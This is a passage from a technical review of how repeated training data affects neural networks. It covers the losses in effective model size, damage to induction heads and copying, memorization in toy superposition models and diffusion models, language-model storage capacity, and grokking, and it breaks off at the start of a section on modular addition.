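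The damage can be measured as a fall in effective model size, the size of a model trained without repeats that would reach the same loss. A model with 800 million parameters performed worst when 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training total, were repeated about 100 times. It then did almost as badly as a model with 340 million parameters.

Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool many times did little harm. The damage peaked in between, at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero because the model had memorized it. The number of repeats that did the most damage depended on model size. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about 0.55 times their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, models below 100 million parameters were barely affected, and the damage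 was worst at around 1 billion parameters.

When repeated data made up 90% of training, held-out loss also peaked over time. It fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

### The worst number of repeats

With the fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, the 800-million-parameter model trained on 125 tokens per parameter and the smallest models on many thousands. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (June 2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues therefore reran the loss experiment with budgets based on the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They again took 10% of the training tokens from a repeated pool, and they measured how much computation a model without repeats would need to reach the same loss.

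| Parameters | Worst repeat count | Size of the pool | Computation wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

Leaving out the repeated text would have removed about a tenth of these models' training, so at the worst repeat count, including it was worse than leaving it out. Loss rose by only 1.0% to 4.2% across the experiment, but loss falls so slowly with computation that undoing even a small increase takes a lot of extra computation. The 33% figure is rough because it depends on a curve fitted to six models and each setting had only one training run.

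The worst repeat count fell almost in proportion to model size:

R_peak ≈ 2.31 × 10^10 / N^0.96

For 800 million parameters, this gives about 66 repeats. That is fairly close to the 100 or so that Hernandez and colleagues found using six times as much text per parameter. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, the best number of repeats also fell as model size increased.

Extrapolating the formula much further would be a mistake, because it reaches a single repeat at about 62 billion parameters and has no meaning beyond that size. Hernandez and colleagues' own fit predicts significant damage from as few as two repeats in models with hundreds of billions of parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens. Neither group trained a model near that size.

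Chudnovsky and colleagues also conclude that the most damaging pool grows faster than computation, but their fitted exponent of 0.93 means it grows slightly slower. It does grow much faster than the whole training set.

### How an induction head copies

Hernandez and colleagues looked for damage inside their models using a test from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving each earlier token a share of its attention. An induction head works with another head in an earlier layer.

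Suppose that a passage has mentioned "Potter", which the model reads as the two tokens "Pot" and "ter", and that "Pot" has just appeared again:

1. At the first mention, the head in the earlier layer copied information about "Pot" into the activations at "ter".
2. At the second "Pot", the induction head attends to tokens that carry the information "the token before me was Pot". It finds "ter".
3. The induction head then raises the probability that "ter" comes next.

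The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It is therefore a clear case of generalization, which makes it useful for testing whether memorization harms general abilities.

The prefix-matching score measures the second step. Olsson and colleagues give the model a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times, so knowledge of real text doesn't help. The score is the average share of attention that a head gives, at each token, to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats.

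A high prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee that the third step, writing the copied token, works. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to identify the training examples that help induction heads form. It did worse with prefix matching alone than with a measure of the whole head, including the part that writes the copied token.

### Copying suffers more than general prediction

To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues measured each model's loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. A model that can copy should predict the later copies very easily. The table shows the results when repeated text made up 3% of training, at the most harmful number of repeats.

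| Measure | Fall in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Copying | 3-fold, at several model sizes |
| Prefix matching | 1.47-fold on average, or about a third |
| General held-out loss | at most 1.15-fold |

(One passage of the paper gives a twofold fall for prefix matching, but the 1.47 agrees with the 32% in its summary.)

The evidence that repetition damages copying is stronger than the evidence that it damages induction heads. Copying suffered more than general loss at every share of repeated text that Hernandez and colleagues tried. Induction heads' prefix matching clearly suffered more than general loss only at the lower shares, and the researchers call this result less conclusive.

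Comparing effective sizes across measures can also be misleading. If a score barely improves as models grow, a small drop in the score will look like a large drop in effective size, which could exaggerate the contrast in the table. But this can't explain the most extreme result, in which the loss of a two-layer model trained on 50% repeated text did not fall at all from one copy of the paragraph to the next. The same happened with an extract of only 125 characters, so the length of the passage wasn't the cause.

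The failures appear in individual predictions. In one-layer models, the model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot" for the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph. The model trained on 10% repeated text gave it less than 4%. In two-layer models, the probability of "ley" in the invented word "unDursleyish" was 68% without repeats and 0.4% with them.

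Repetition damaged copying even in one-layer models, which can't contain induction heads because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. A one-layer model copies by a cruder rule that links particular tokens, such as "Pot" and "ters".

Hernandez and colleagues also examined how each head in a two-layer model contributed to its predictions, to see whether the induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it. They found weak, inconclusive signs of both.

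### Does weaker copying mean weaker learning from context?

Induction heads attracted attention partly because they might explain in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using what came earlier in the passage. If so, damage to these heads would affect much more than how the model handles repeated names. Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence for this explanation in small attention-only models, but their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is correlational.

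Later work suggests a narrower role for induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model but left out the loss on every token the model could have predicted by copying an earlier pair. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model.

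It still learned tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming a country's capital after seeing a few examples with other countries. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model.

A model that copies badly may therefore still be able to learn from examples in its context. But repeated data may damage more than copying. Hernandez and colleagues found that the general benefit of a longer context also shrank at the worst repeat count, though less than copying did.

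### What fine-tuning repaired

To see whether the damage lasts, Hernandez and colleagues took a model trained on 90% repeated text, at the worst repeat count, and fine-tuned it on new Python code. The repetition had reduced its effective size 73-fold. After fine-tuning, the model was equivalent to one 1.6 times smaller that had trained on Python from scratch. (Another passage describes the starting model as having 50% repeated text and a tenfold reduction.)

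Most of the damage was therefore repairable, and the model forgot the repeated text after a modest amount of fine-tuning. But the earlier training had hindered it in learning Python. For several billion tokens, it lagged well behind a model pretrained on unique text before catching up.

The researchers measured this recovery by loss on Python, not by copying or prefix matching, so the induction heads may have recovered, or the model may have learned to predict code well without them.

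### Does memorized text take up the room?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated text uses capacity that general circuits need. They support this with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. If 10% of the training tokens are repeats, a model that memorizes them perfectly but otherwise predicts like the smaller model has an average training loss of

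0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training could favor memorization even at the cost of half the model's effective size.

The suggestion also explains the peak. The model can't memorize a large pool repeated a few times, because the pool is too big and the model sees it too rarely. It can easily memorize a tiny pool, which takes up little of its capacity. It can also memorize a medium-sized pool, but only by using a large fraction of its capacity.

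The calculation shows that such an exchange would lower the training loss, but not that the exchange is necessary, since a network with enough capacity for both would reach an even lower loss. Hernandez and colleagues didn't measure how much of the network the memorized text occupied.

An estimate is possible, though. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings until they could store no more, and arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. To store a passage, a model needs only the information that it couldn't have predicted anyway, which is roughly its ordinary loss on that passage in bits. Combining the two gives the following for the pools that did the most damage:

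| Model | Worst pool | Bits needed to store it | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million parameters (Hernandez and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 290 million | 10% |
| 344 million (Chudnovsky and colleagues) | 4.5 million tokens | 20 million | 1.6% |
| 34 million (Chudnovsky and colleagues) | 50,000 tokens | 0.35 million | 0.3% |

None of these fractions is large. The 800-million-parameter model lost the equivalent of more than half its parameters, even though the repeated text should have fitted into a tenth of them. Excluding the token embedding parameters raises the last two shares only to about 3% and 2%. The estimate assumes that networks store text efficiently. A network that has only just memorized a passage might spread it over far more parameters than it needs, in which case the capacity explanation could still be correct.

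Chudnovsky and colleagues varied training length sixteenfold for their four smallest models, and the most damaging repeat count for each model size stayed about the same. Repeats always made up 10% of training, so the pool of repeated documents at that count was about 16 times larger in the longest runs than in the shortest. This is another difficulty for the idea that the pool does its damage by filling up the network, because the most damaging pool size should then depend on the size of the network, not on training length.

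How often the model sees each document seems to matter more. The damage may be worst when a model has seen the text just often enough to memorize it, and larger models need fewer exposures to do so. That would fit Hernandez and colleagues' finding that the damage peaks where loss on the repeated text nears zero. But the peaks are broad, so the data can't confirm or rule this out.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether capacity matters. Morris and colleagues found that double descent on random strings began exactly when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, which supports the idea for a dataset as a whole. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small models on arithmetic and factual recall together, and no model of any size could extend the arithmetic to new cases. If limited capacity were the problem, the larger models should have managed both tasks.

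*Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorized noisy examples of reasoning tasks. The memorization circuits appeared to include the circuits for the general task, and memorizing the noise did little harm to performance on new cases. In that setting, memorization built on the general circuits rather than replacing them.

### The same peak without attention heads

Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained a similar peak from linear regression. Their model is given only some of the inputs that determine the number it has to predict. The hidden inputs act like noise because the model can wrongly attribute their effects to the visible ones.

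The training set has one group of examples that appear once and another group that appear r times each. Given the visible inputs, the expected test error is

‖β_out‖² × [1 + tr(G⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)G⁻¹)], where G = C_u + rC_d

Here β_out contains the true weights of the hidden inputs, C_u and C_d are matrices summarizing the visible inputs of the unique and repeated examples, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The important part is r². An example repeated r times counts r times in the fit, and because every copy contains the same error, the variance it adds grows with r².

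A simple average shows why this is harmful. With 1,000 independent measurements, the average has a variance of 1/1,000 of a single measurement's. If 900 are independent and the other 100 are really 10 measurements counted 10 times each, the variance is

(900 + 10 × 10²)/1,000² = 0.0019

That is as bad as having only 526 independent measurements. Throwing away the repeated ones would leave 900.

An average would get steadily worse as the repeats were concentrated in fewer examples. A regression with many weights can recover because it can fit a single example exactly by adjusting its weights in one direction and barely changing them in others. When only a few examples are repeated, the error affects only a few directions. The damage is greatest when the pool of repeated examples is small enough for each one to strongly influence the weights but large enough to affect many directions.

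This weakens the case for the capacity explanation. The peak in loss can't be taken as a sign that memorized text is displacing induction heads, because linear regression shows a peak too and has no induction heads. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) found that mixing data from sources with different statistics can also produce several peaks in linear models, even when the labels are noiseless.

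Capacity still matters in a weaker sense. When Chudnovsky and colleagues gave the regression more inputs, the peak moved to larger pools, as it does with larger language models. The peak may well be a general statistical effect. But the regression does no copying, so a separate explanation is needed for why copying suffers more than general prediction.

Repetition may weaken copying because a model needs induction heads less on text it has memorized, so training reinforces them less. This probably isn't the whole cause, because copying suffered badly when only 3% of the training text was repeated, while Şahin and colleagues had to remove the training signal from all copyable tokens, nearly a third of the total, to weaken copying. When they removed the same number of tokens at random for the first 5,000 steps, the model copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for normal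 training.

### Repetition can also help circuits form

Repetition doesn't always harm general circuits. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on a recall task that they usually solve with an induction head. Asking about two of the tokens more often than the rest made the ability emerge up to twice as fast, and repeating the relevant token within a passage made it emerge up to four times as fast. These gains held on test data without repetition, although too much repetition led to overfitting.

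Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that repetition helped in an experiment much closer in design to that of Hernandez and colleagues. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the model saw 50,000 randomly chosen examples 3,000 times each and the others far less often, it could recognize 69 out of 100 divisors, up from 37.

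The tasks probably explain the difference. In these experiments, the same rule applies to the repeated examples and all the others, so learning to fit the repeated ones can help the model with the rest. No rule predicts the exact wording of a news story, so after a while the model can improve its predictions of that story only by memorizing it.

### No comparison in newer models

Chudnovsky and colleagues updated the loss experiment but did not measure copying or prefix matching. No published work appears to have repeated the induction-head result at compute-optimal budgets.

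A different training method could also change the result. Hernandez and colleagues did not test weight decay or other regularization, and Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01. Much stronger weight decay greatly reduces the harm from repeating a whole corpus. It might also protect induction heads from a small repeated pool, but this is a guess based on its effect on loss.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) explains why the Pythia models are a limited test of the effects of repetition. One set of models was trained on the original corpus and another on the same corpus with near-duplicates removed. Removing duplicates left about 207 billion tokens, but both sets trained on about 300 billion. The deduplicated models therefore went through their text about 1.45 times, which replaces one kind of repetition with another.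 Even a clean comparison might find nothing if the duplicates in the original corpus were repeated too few or too many times to do harm.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured prefix matching in eight small, finished open models, including some from the Pythia family. Scores ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, where chance would give about 0.011. Web text contains many duplicates, so ordinary duplication evidently doesn't stop strong induction heads from forming. But we can't tell whether it weakens them without comparing these models to matching ones trained on unique text.

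## When does a network store examples instead of general features?

A network tends to store individual training examples when its training set has too few different examples for it to learn the features they share. In a toy network whose features researchers know in advance, the network learns general features once each feature has appeared in about ten different examples. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, go through a similar change as their training sets grow.

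Language models are harder to judge. Researchers have used a language model's predictions to estimate how much it can store, but they didn't examine its activations. None of these experiments compares the internals of data-constrained and compute-optimal language models, so we can only infer what the results imply for such models.

### Two dimensions for 10,000 features

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks on an unlimited supply of new examples. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples.

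Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent 99.9% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1, so a typical example contains about ten features. The researchers scaled every list to length 1. The network compresses the list x into two numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds a two-number direction for each feature, b is a list of adjustments called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′. Because h has only two numbers, the researchers could draw every feature and every example as an arrow on a page.

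With a small training set, the feature arrows looked like noise, but the arrows for the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Henighan and colleagues call the directions of these example arrows data-point features, because each one represents a single example. When the training set was large, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

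The polygon lets the network store examples exactly. For instance, the network could place six examples that have no features in common at the corners of a hexagon, √2 from the centre. The first example's vector then has a dot product of 2 with itself, 1 with each of its two neighbours, and −1, −1 and −2 with the other three. The biases subtract the equivalent of 1 from each of these values, and ReLU sets negative values to 0. This leaves 1 for the first example and 0 for the rest, so the network reproduces the first example exactly.

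In principle, this works for any number of examples that share no features. With more corners, neighbouring arrows point in nearly the same direction and must be longer to stay distinguishable. Six examples need arrows of length 1.4, and 100 need arrows of length about 22.5. Stored examples suit superposition very well because the network receives only one at a time, so they can't interfere with each other the way two features of the same example can.

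### How much room each example gets

To measure how much of the space an example occupies, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality as

D_i = |h_i|² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here h_i is the arrow for example i, ĥ_i is an arrow of length 1 in the same direction, and the sum runs over all T examples, including i. If no other example has any component in that direction, the sum is |h_i|² and D_i is 1, so the example has a dimension to itself. Any overlap with other examples' arrows makes D_i smaller.

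In a regular polygon, every arrow has the same length, r, and the arrows are spaced 360/T degrees apart. The formula becomes

D_i = r² / (r² Σ_j cos²(360°j/T)) = 1/(T/2) = 2/T

The sum is T/2 because the average of cos² around a polygon with three or more corners is one half. For a triangle, the three terms are 1, ¼ and ¼, which add up to 3/2, so each example gets two thirds of a dimension. Together, the T examples use exactly the two dimensions available.

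The networks trained on small sets matched this prediction, while each feature's dimensionality stayed close to zero. In the networks trained on large sets, the five pentagon features had high dimensionality. Their values were somewhat below the expected 2/5 because thousands of other features, each with a tiny arrow, still added to the sum.

### More data makes the network worse at first

Between the stage where the network stored examples and the stage where it stored general features, test loss rose as the training set grew, which is double descent in the amount of data. Henighan and colleagues found the same rise in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. For some combinations of network and dataset size, increasing either one made the results worse. Lower weight decay made the effect stronger.

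The bump was tiny in absolute terms. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1, and the loss in the original experiment peaked at about 1.01. The general solution also improves the loss very little. Its five features out of 10,000 account for 0.05% of an average example, so rebuilding them perfectly would lower the loss by about 0.0005. Because the network barely succeeds at its task, the experiment is useful for what it shows about the network's representations.

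Two outside researchers published replications alongside the paper by Henighan and colleagues. Adam Jermyn found the same pattern, but general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and test loss in the middle range went as high as 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each ten times as common, and also tried other loss functions and an extra ReLU. Double descent appeared in all these versions. The change from storing examples to storing general features is therefore fairly robust, although the dataset size at which it happens varies.

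### Ten different examples of each feature

Jermyn then tested two explanations for when general features appear. One was that weight decay keeps the network's parameters too small for it to keep using long vectors. If so, stronger weight decay should make general features appear earlier, but it made no difference. The other was that the network needs to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the features around it.

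The second explanation fit the results much better. When Jermyn varied how common the features were, the change came when each feature had appeared about ten times. At a frequency of 0.1%, that takes about 10,000 examples. Networks with more hidden dimensions fit this pattern less closely, so frequency probably isn't the whole explanation.

These ten appearances are in ten different examples, so repeating one example doesn't add to the count. Henighan and colleagues trained every network for 50,000 updates, each using the whole training set, so even the networks that stored their examples had trained for 50,000 epochs. If a feature appears in only one example, nothing in the data distinguishes it from the nine or so other features in that example, and repeating the example doesn't change this. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of unique text would make them lose their rarest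 features first, and extra epochs alone wouldn't restore those features.

### One repeated example can displace a feature

Jermyn also repeated a single example within a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies changed nothing. With five copies, the network represented that example with its own vector alongside four general features, and no longer represented the fifth feature.

A rough calculation gives about the right number of copies at which the network starts storing an example instead of a feature. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 equally common features, rebuilding one feature perfectly would remove about 3 units of squared error from the training set. Storing an example that appears five times removes 5 units, so it is a better use of an arrow. With ten times as much fresh data, the calculation suggests that an example would need about 30 copies before the network stored it instead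 of a feature.

Hernandez and colleagues proposed this displacement as the reason language models trained on repeated text are worse at copying, and it is directly visible in this small network. But the network has room for only five features, so it can't store an example without losing some of its general features. A language model with thousands of dimensions might keep both.

### The confusing middle range

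At first, the researchers couldn't tell what networks in the middle range were doing. That was worrying, because those networks might have contradicted the idea that networks represent features as directions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan traced much of the confusion to poor optimization, which is hard to avoid with so few dimensions. They present this as a preliminary result.

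They tried a range of learning rates and found that storing examples gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which general features do. At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. Ordinary training therefore finds general features at Jermyn's ten appearances per feature, long before they become the best way to fit the training set. Between ten and 500 appearances, the outcome depends on the optimizer, and a better one could well produce more memorization.

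Anthropic found that as the dataset grows from about 1,000 to 500,000 examples, the network gradually shifts from memorizing single examples to memorizing clusters of examples that share features. Any two examples share a feature only about 1% of the time, but in a set of 1,000, each example overlaps with about ten others, and the network can no longer store every example exactly. A direction can therefore represent something between one example and a general property.

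### What the toy network leaves out

The toy network only has to copy its input. It has no attention heads and doesn't predict text, and its features are all independent, equally common and equally important. The features of real text are correlated and vary widely in frequency and importance, so a language model may well store examples of rare subjects while learning general features for common ones.

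"General" has a clear meaning here only because the researchers made the data themselves and so know its true features, which nobody can list for real text. When 1,000 examples are built from 10,000 features, listing the examples is shorter than listing the features and describes the data just as accurately, so storing the examples isn't an error.

Some evidence suggests that toy models of this kind are informative about language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with its toy model, in which loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. But this result concerns features in general, so it doesn't show that the toy models are also right about stored examples.

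### Stored images inside diffusion models

The best evidence for data-point features in large networks comes from diffusion models. Such a model learns to remove noise from images and then generates a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, began with a mathematical analysis of a simple denoiser that has one hidden layer:

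f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

They proved that two quite different solutions can each be a local minimum, meaning that no small change to the weights would lower the loss:

- If the layer has at least as many neurons as there are training images, and the images are clearly distinct, each image can have its own neuron. The neuron's weights are a scaled copy of the image. A stored image then activates one neuron strongly and the others hardly at all.
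- If there are many more images than neurons, and the images fall into well-sampled groups, a set of neurons can hold the main ways in which the images of a group vary. An image then activates the whole set more evenly.

The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find these solutions, but in practice training did find them. When Zhang and colleagues trained the denoiser on five photographs of faces, the five faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 faces, the weights held general patterns instead. The second network also trained for 80 times as many steps and with much weaker weight decay, so the number of images wasn't the only difference. However, the researchers report that small changes to the settings didn't alter the result.

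If some training images appear only as exact copies while others come from well-sampled groups, one network can store the duplicates in dedicated neurons and learn general patterns for the rest. The researchers saw this in the simple denoiser. They also saw EDM, a full diffusion model, memorize the duplicated part of its training set and still generate new images based on the remainder.

To test the idea in larger models, Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly each image activated one of the model's layers, using the standard deviation of the activations. Activity was more balanced for new images than for memorized ones, which produced a few very strong activations. The table shows how well the standard deviation separated memorized images from new ones. The third column is the chance that a randomly chosen memorized image has a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen new one.

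| Model | Training images | Chance of correct ranking | Memorized images found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| DiT-L/4 | ImageNet subset | 99.5% | 91.2% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | LAION | 98.7% | 96.1% |

For the first two models, the researchers counted an image as memorized if its similarity to a training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5. They left out everything in between, which made the test easier. The pattern still holds across three different models, which is much stronger evidence than the toy network alone.

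Stored examples take different forms in the two theories. They overlap heavily in Henighan and colleagues' network because they share two dimensions, while each example in Zhang and colleagues' denoiser has its own neuron and barely overlaps with anything. This difference is probably due to how much space each network has. It matters for entanglement because an example with its own neuron needn't disturb any other feature. A language model has far fewer neurons than training passages, but it may have enough for the small number of passages repeated hundreds of times in its training data.

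### How many images it takes

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) tracked the change as the training set grows. They trained diffusion models on 38 dataset sizes for each of four image collections and sorted each model's output into three kinds. Memorized images were near-copies of training images. Generalized images were new every time. The third kind, which they call spurious, kept reappearing in the output but matched nothing in the training set.

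| Image collection | Memorization begins to fall | Memorization levels off |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4,000 images | 32,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| LSUN-Church (church photographs) | 2,000 | 16,000 |

Spurious images were most common in the middle of the change from storing examples to learning general patterns. One showed a shirt with a single sleeve, although the shirts in the training set had either two sleeves or none. Pham and colleagues interpret these images as the first sign of generalization, because the model has begun to produce something it was never shown. The clusters in the toy network also appear partway through this change, but nobody has shown that they have the same cause as the spurious images.

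Larger networks made the change at larger training set sizes. Doubling the network's width moved the peak in spurious images from 2,568 to 5,862 training images on CIFAR-10, but only from 4,862 to 6,086 on churches. Doubling the width should roughly quadruple the number of parameters, so the number of images a network memorizes doesn't rise in proportion to its size.

Longer training can also lead a network to store examples. According to the theory cited in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the number of updates before a diffusion model starts to memorize is proportional to the size of its dataset, which means a fixed number of epochs at a fixed batch size. The paper conjectures that most practical training runs use so much data that they stop before this point. A developer with too few images who makes more passes over them could reach it.

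The rise in test loss carries over less reliably. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work that found a peak when the model is trained on each image with one noise sample, but no peak with unlimited samples. In practice, diffusion models are trained on each image with many noise samples, and they overfit harmfully. The absence of a peak in test loss is therefore not evidence that a network skipped the stage of storing examples.

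*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) extends the analysis to diffusion models that generate text and reports that memorization and generalization coexist in them. Most language models instead predict one token at a time, and the main evidence about them concerns how much they can store.

### How much can a language model store?

Morris and colleagues got their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on data with nothing general to learn. Each example was a string of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each string contains 704 bits. If a model predicts a string better than chance, it must have stored at least part of it, and the improvement, in bits, is the amount stored.

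As the number of strings grew, the total amount stored rose to a clear limit. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter, which is enough for about 35,700 complete strings. Beyond that number, a model stores the same total but less of each string. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters doubled their memory use but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

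Other estimates are lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimated 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimated 0.5 to 1. In all three studies, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the data and the training method.

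How much a model stores per parameter also depends on how often it sees each example. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 35,700 strings saw each one about 57,000 times. A language model that makes four or even sixteen passes over its text will probably store much less than 3.6 bits per parameter.

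Basareh and colleagues also dispute that a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts for up to 40,000 passes, and searched extensively for the best training settings. The number of facts a model could recall perfectly grew exponentially with its width. But their parameter count leaves out the embeddings, which grew with the number of facts because each new entity needed its own token. The embeddings can hold information about those entities, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict a fixed limit on bits per parameter when embeddings are counted.

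### Does a full model start to generalize?

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached a model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to save space by sharing information between passages, and that this sharing is generalization.

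Two other findings fit this account. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large datasets completed training sequences barely more often than unseen ones, so most of their successes came from good prediction rather than storage. The text they did store was mostly unusual. Of the 20 sequences one model memorized most strongly, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could recite one Japanese sequence from a single token.

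A model with 300 million parameters that can store 3.6 bits per parameter has a capacity of 1.08 billion bits. If each token of ordinary text contains about 4 bits that the model can't predict, it can store about 270 million tokens, or roughly one per parameter. The table compares this with several ways of filling the compute-optimal budget of 6 billion training tokens.

| Unique tokens | Epochs | Size of the dataset relative to capacity |
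|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1 | 22 times |
| 1.5 billion | 4 | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 billion | 12 | 1.9 times |
| 0.27 billion | 22 | equal |

The training set of a compute-optimal model is therefore far too large for the model to store, and the same is true for most data-constrained models. At twelve epochs, the dataset is still nearly twice as large as the model could hold, yet Chai and Xiong's formula already gives a penalty of 0.15 bits per byte. Repetition evidently does much of its harm even when the model can't store the whole dataset, perhaps because it stores part of it.

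A model can also generalize when it has enough capacity to store all of its training data. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million unique tokens. At the loss they report, that text contains about one billion bits, and the model's capacity would be about five billion. With strong weight decay, the model still predicted new text better than their smaller models did, so the claim that models begin to generalize only when they are full can't be right for every training method.

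Song and Ye reached the same conclusion with a task that has an exact rule, division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models had far more capacity than they needed to store the training examples but learned the rule straight away. To explain this, the researchers compared how many epochs a model took to learn the rule with how many it took to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Models that learned the rule faster than they memorized the random answers generalized without delay, whatever their capacity.

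Spare capacity still matters because it makes memorization faster. In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of epochs needed to memorize a dataset was about

12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. A dataset that would fill half the model takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize, but one that would fill only 2% takes about 15. These are small models and random answers, so the numbers won't carry over to text. The direction of the effect probably will, and it is unfavourable for developers who respond to a shortage of text by training a larger model on what they have.

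## Can more passes over the same data turn memorization into generalization?

More passes over the same data can turn memorization into generalization, but researchers have clearly shown this only in small networks learning tasks with an exact rule. Even then, the training set has to contain enough different examples. With too few, the network keeps memorizing, and a network that has already learned the rule can lose it.

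None of this evidence comes from data-constrained language models. Some researchers report similar delays in language models, but those models were trained on almost all their text only once, so the reports can't show what repetition does.

*Agentic Large Language Models* presents late generalization as a possible way around the shortage of text, since a developer who can't find more data could keep training on the same data until the model learns a general solution.

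### A thousandfold delay

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic. The best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as equal. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1.

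The network trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn how the symbols were related from the entries alone.

Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of its training examples right. Its accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely moved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around a million steps, or about 110,000 epochs at the researchers' usual batch size. If the run had stopped at step 10,000, the network would have appeared to have only memorized its examples.

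Power and colleagues made this run extreme by training without weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of data. On a harder table of combined permutations of five objects, the network could generalize when trained on about 25% to 30% of the entries. In that range, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long.

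With larger training sets, accuracy on training and test examples rose roughly together. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, also found no delay between the two when they provided enough data. Song and Ye predicted, from how quickly networks memorize and generalize, that for primes above about 168 no size of network would show the delay in every run. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed it in every run.

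Grokking is therefore typical of networks that have only just enough data to generalize. That makes it relevant to data scarcity, but a developer can benefit from it only if the amount of data falls within a fairly narrow range.

### How the network learned to add

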